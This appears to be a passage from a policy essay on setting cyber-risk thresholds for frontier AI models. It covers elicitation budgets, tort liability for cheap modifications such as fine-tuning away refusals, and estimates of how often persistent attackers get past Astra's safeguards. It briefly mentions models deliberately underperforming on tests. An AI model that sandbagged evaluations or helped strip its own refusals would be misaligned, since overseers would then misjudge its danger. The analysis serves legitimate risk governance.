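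The rules may still be well designed. They are meant to decide who takes on a developer's duties, and it would make little sense to require safety reports from everyone who spends $36 on fine-tuning. Criminals would ignore the requirement. But if the person making a cheap modification has no duty to assess it, the original developer has to do so before release. SB 1047 would have made the original developer explicitly responsible, while the EU code does this less directly by requiring developers to match the elicitation abilities of likely attackers.

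This is much harder for an open-weight model. The Code lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but no developer can recall published weights. The assessment before release therefore also has to allow for later modifications.

### Foreseeable modification in tort

Tort law lets people seek compensation after they are harmed, including in cases where a product has been modified. In American product liability cases, manufacturers often argue that somebody substantially altered the product after the sale. Some courts reject this defence if the alteration was reasonably foreseeable. This reasoning suggests that AI developers should expect modifications that are cheap, effective and already described in published research. A developer would have trouble arguing that retries or a better scaffold were unforeseeable, since both are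 standard methods in cyber evaluations.

But courts don't all treat foreseeability the same way. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker wasn't liable for the resulting injury, even if the maker could have foreseen the change. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a maker may still have a duty to warn people about the danger of such changes.

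Training an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests resembles cutting a hole in the safety gate. Running the same model in a better scaffold leaves the product unchanged, so the developer might find it harder to argue that somebody had altered it. Courts may not accept the analogy, and they may not treat a model as a product at all.

A victim would also have to show that the model contributed to the harm. The developer could reply that the attacker's crime was the real cause, or that another available model would have worked just as well. A range of results for both models, at the attacker's budget, would help a court assess the second reply. The test would have to use the attacker's version of the model and the same tools, which the victim may not be able to identify.

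Liability could also discourage testing. If a developer's own report shows that a $36 modification makes its model dangerous, a victim's lawyers can use it to prove that the developer knew. A developer that never tried the modification has no such report. Rules like Appendix 3.2 reduce the incentive to avoid testing, since they require developers to look for dangerous modifications.

### From test scores to expected harm

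A score on a hacking test is only an indirect measure of the harm that a threshold is meant to prevent. The EU code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a qualitative rating, such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities and of damage in euros.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the French non-profit SaferAI, shows how a developer could turn a test score into such an estimate. It presents nine models of different kinds of attack, each divided into steps from MITRE ATT&CK. Human experts and language models simulating experts estimated how a given score on Cybench or a second benchmark would affect the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. Repeated random simulations then combined these estimates into a distribution of possible harm.

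The harm estimate from a model like this depends on the configuration used to get the benchmark score. For example, DeepSeek v4 Flash's Cybench score rose by about 10 percentage points with a higher spending limit, which could change the estimate too. An evaluator could run the model with both scores and report the resulting range of harm.

The highest score can overstate the risk, because not every attacker will pay for the configuration that produces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups each make 10 attempts a year and that each success causes $1 million in damage. If every group uses AISI's 2-million-token configuration, 5% of attempts succeed and the damage is $100 million. If every group uses 50 million tokens, 30% succeed and the damage is $600 million. If only a quarter of the groups pay for the larger budget and the rest use the smaller one, about 11% succeed and the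 damage is $225 million. In that last case, a regulator with a $500 million limit who assumed that every group used the larger budget would wrongly conclude that the damage exceeded the limit.

Such a calculation requires evidence about how attackers choose their tools, which is scarce. It also requires a decision about how much harm is too much. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines catastrophic risk by harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The act covers only certain kinds of incident, but its financial limit is at least a hundred times lower. Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses "systemic" for both the risks the California law calls catastrophic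 and those the EU's law calls systemic. A model could therefore stay below the level of harm in one OpenAI framework and exceed the level in the other.

### The highest result, a stated budget or a margin

A threshold based on the highest result found makes sense when a single success would be enough to cause a disaster. OpenAI's approach to Critical is close to this, since it gives weight to what experts have seen a model do. But the highest result depends on how hard the testers looked. A company that tries 27 configurations will usually find a higher score than one that tries only the default, so the more careful company could face stricter duties for an equally dangerous model. The highest of many scores may also be partly due to luck.

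Setting a budget makes companies easier to compare. The Princeton group's experiments allowed 8 GPU-hours for each modification, and Appendix 3.2 similarly ties elicitation to particular attackers. But somebody has to choose the attacker and the amount. A budget in dollars also has to change as prices fall. In the invented example, if the price of a token fell tenfold, $1 would buy 50 million tokens instead of 5 million, and the same model's score would rise from 12% to 30%.

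Adding a margin to a standard score takes the least work, because it requires only one test. But the size of the margin is hard to justify, because models gain different amounts from the same modification. On a reverse-engineering test, allowing four attempts instead of one removed 93% of Astra's failures but only 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the margin were defined as a share of remaining failures, one based on Sol would have been much too small for Astra. The two models gained about the same number of percentage points, however, so whether one margin suits both depends on the unit used.

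A margin is more useful for covering what testers couldn't measure. For example, under OpenAI's framework, testers who can't stop a model from deliberately underperforming should use a conservative upper estimate of how well it would otherwise do.

Developers can combine these approaches. The EU code requires them to match the relevant attackers and then add a margin. A developer could measure what an attacker can achieve within a stated budget, then allow for cheaper computing and untested scaffolds. It could also treat a single confirmed success on a catastrophic task as decisive. This would leave room for judgement, but outsiders could see which assumptions put the model above or below the threshold.

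### After a model passes the top level

Astra has already reached Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber level, so finding a better configuration couldn't change its classification, but it could still change the safeguards. OpenAI considers three catastrophic scenarios for Astra: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into financial systems. For each one, it asks how much expertise, time and money the model would save an attacker. Results at several budgets would help OpenAI estimate those savings, which can't be read from the classification alone.

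The chance of getting past a model's safeguards also has a range, because it depends on how many times an attacker tries. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors conversations and can ban accounts. But the example shows why a developer should test safeguards against the same persistent attacker it assumes when it tests capability.

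The lower end of the range also matters, because a model that needs an expert's guidance and a large budget to complete an attack calls for different restrictions from one that can do so for a few dollars with a default prompt. OpenAI restricts access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, and results for different kinds of users could help it decide how quickly to expand that access. Its framework also requires a new assessment after a significant change in how people can use a model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing the weights.

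Open-weight models could also affect the safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. Before doing so, it must determine that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Whether an open-weight model has reached the same level depends on its best configuration, so a test with a standard scaffold could miss that the model had reached Critical. If the test were unusually generous, OpenAI could have a reason to relax its safeguards too early.

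Companies with a model above the top level will eventually need to add a higher one. The EU code requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that their model hasn't reached, and for some risks, including cyber offence, they can't use other criteria instead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no cyber level above Critical. A higher tier could specify conditions that current tests leave out, such as a success rate against active human defenders at a stated cost.
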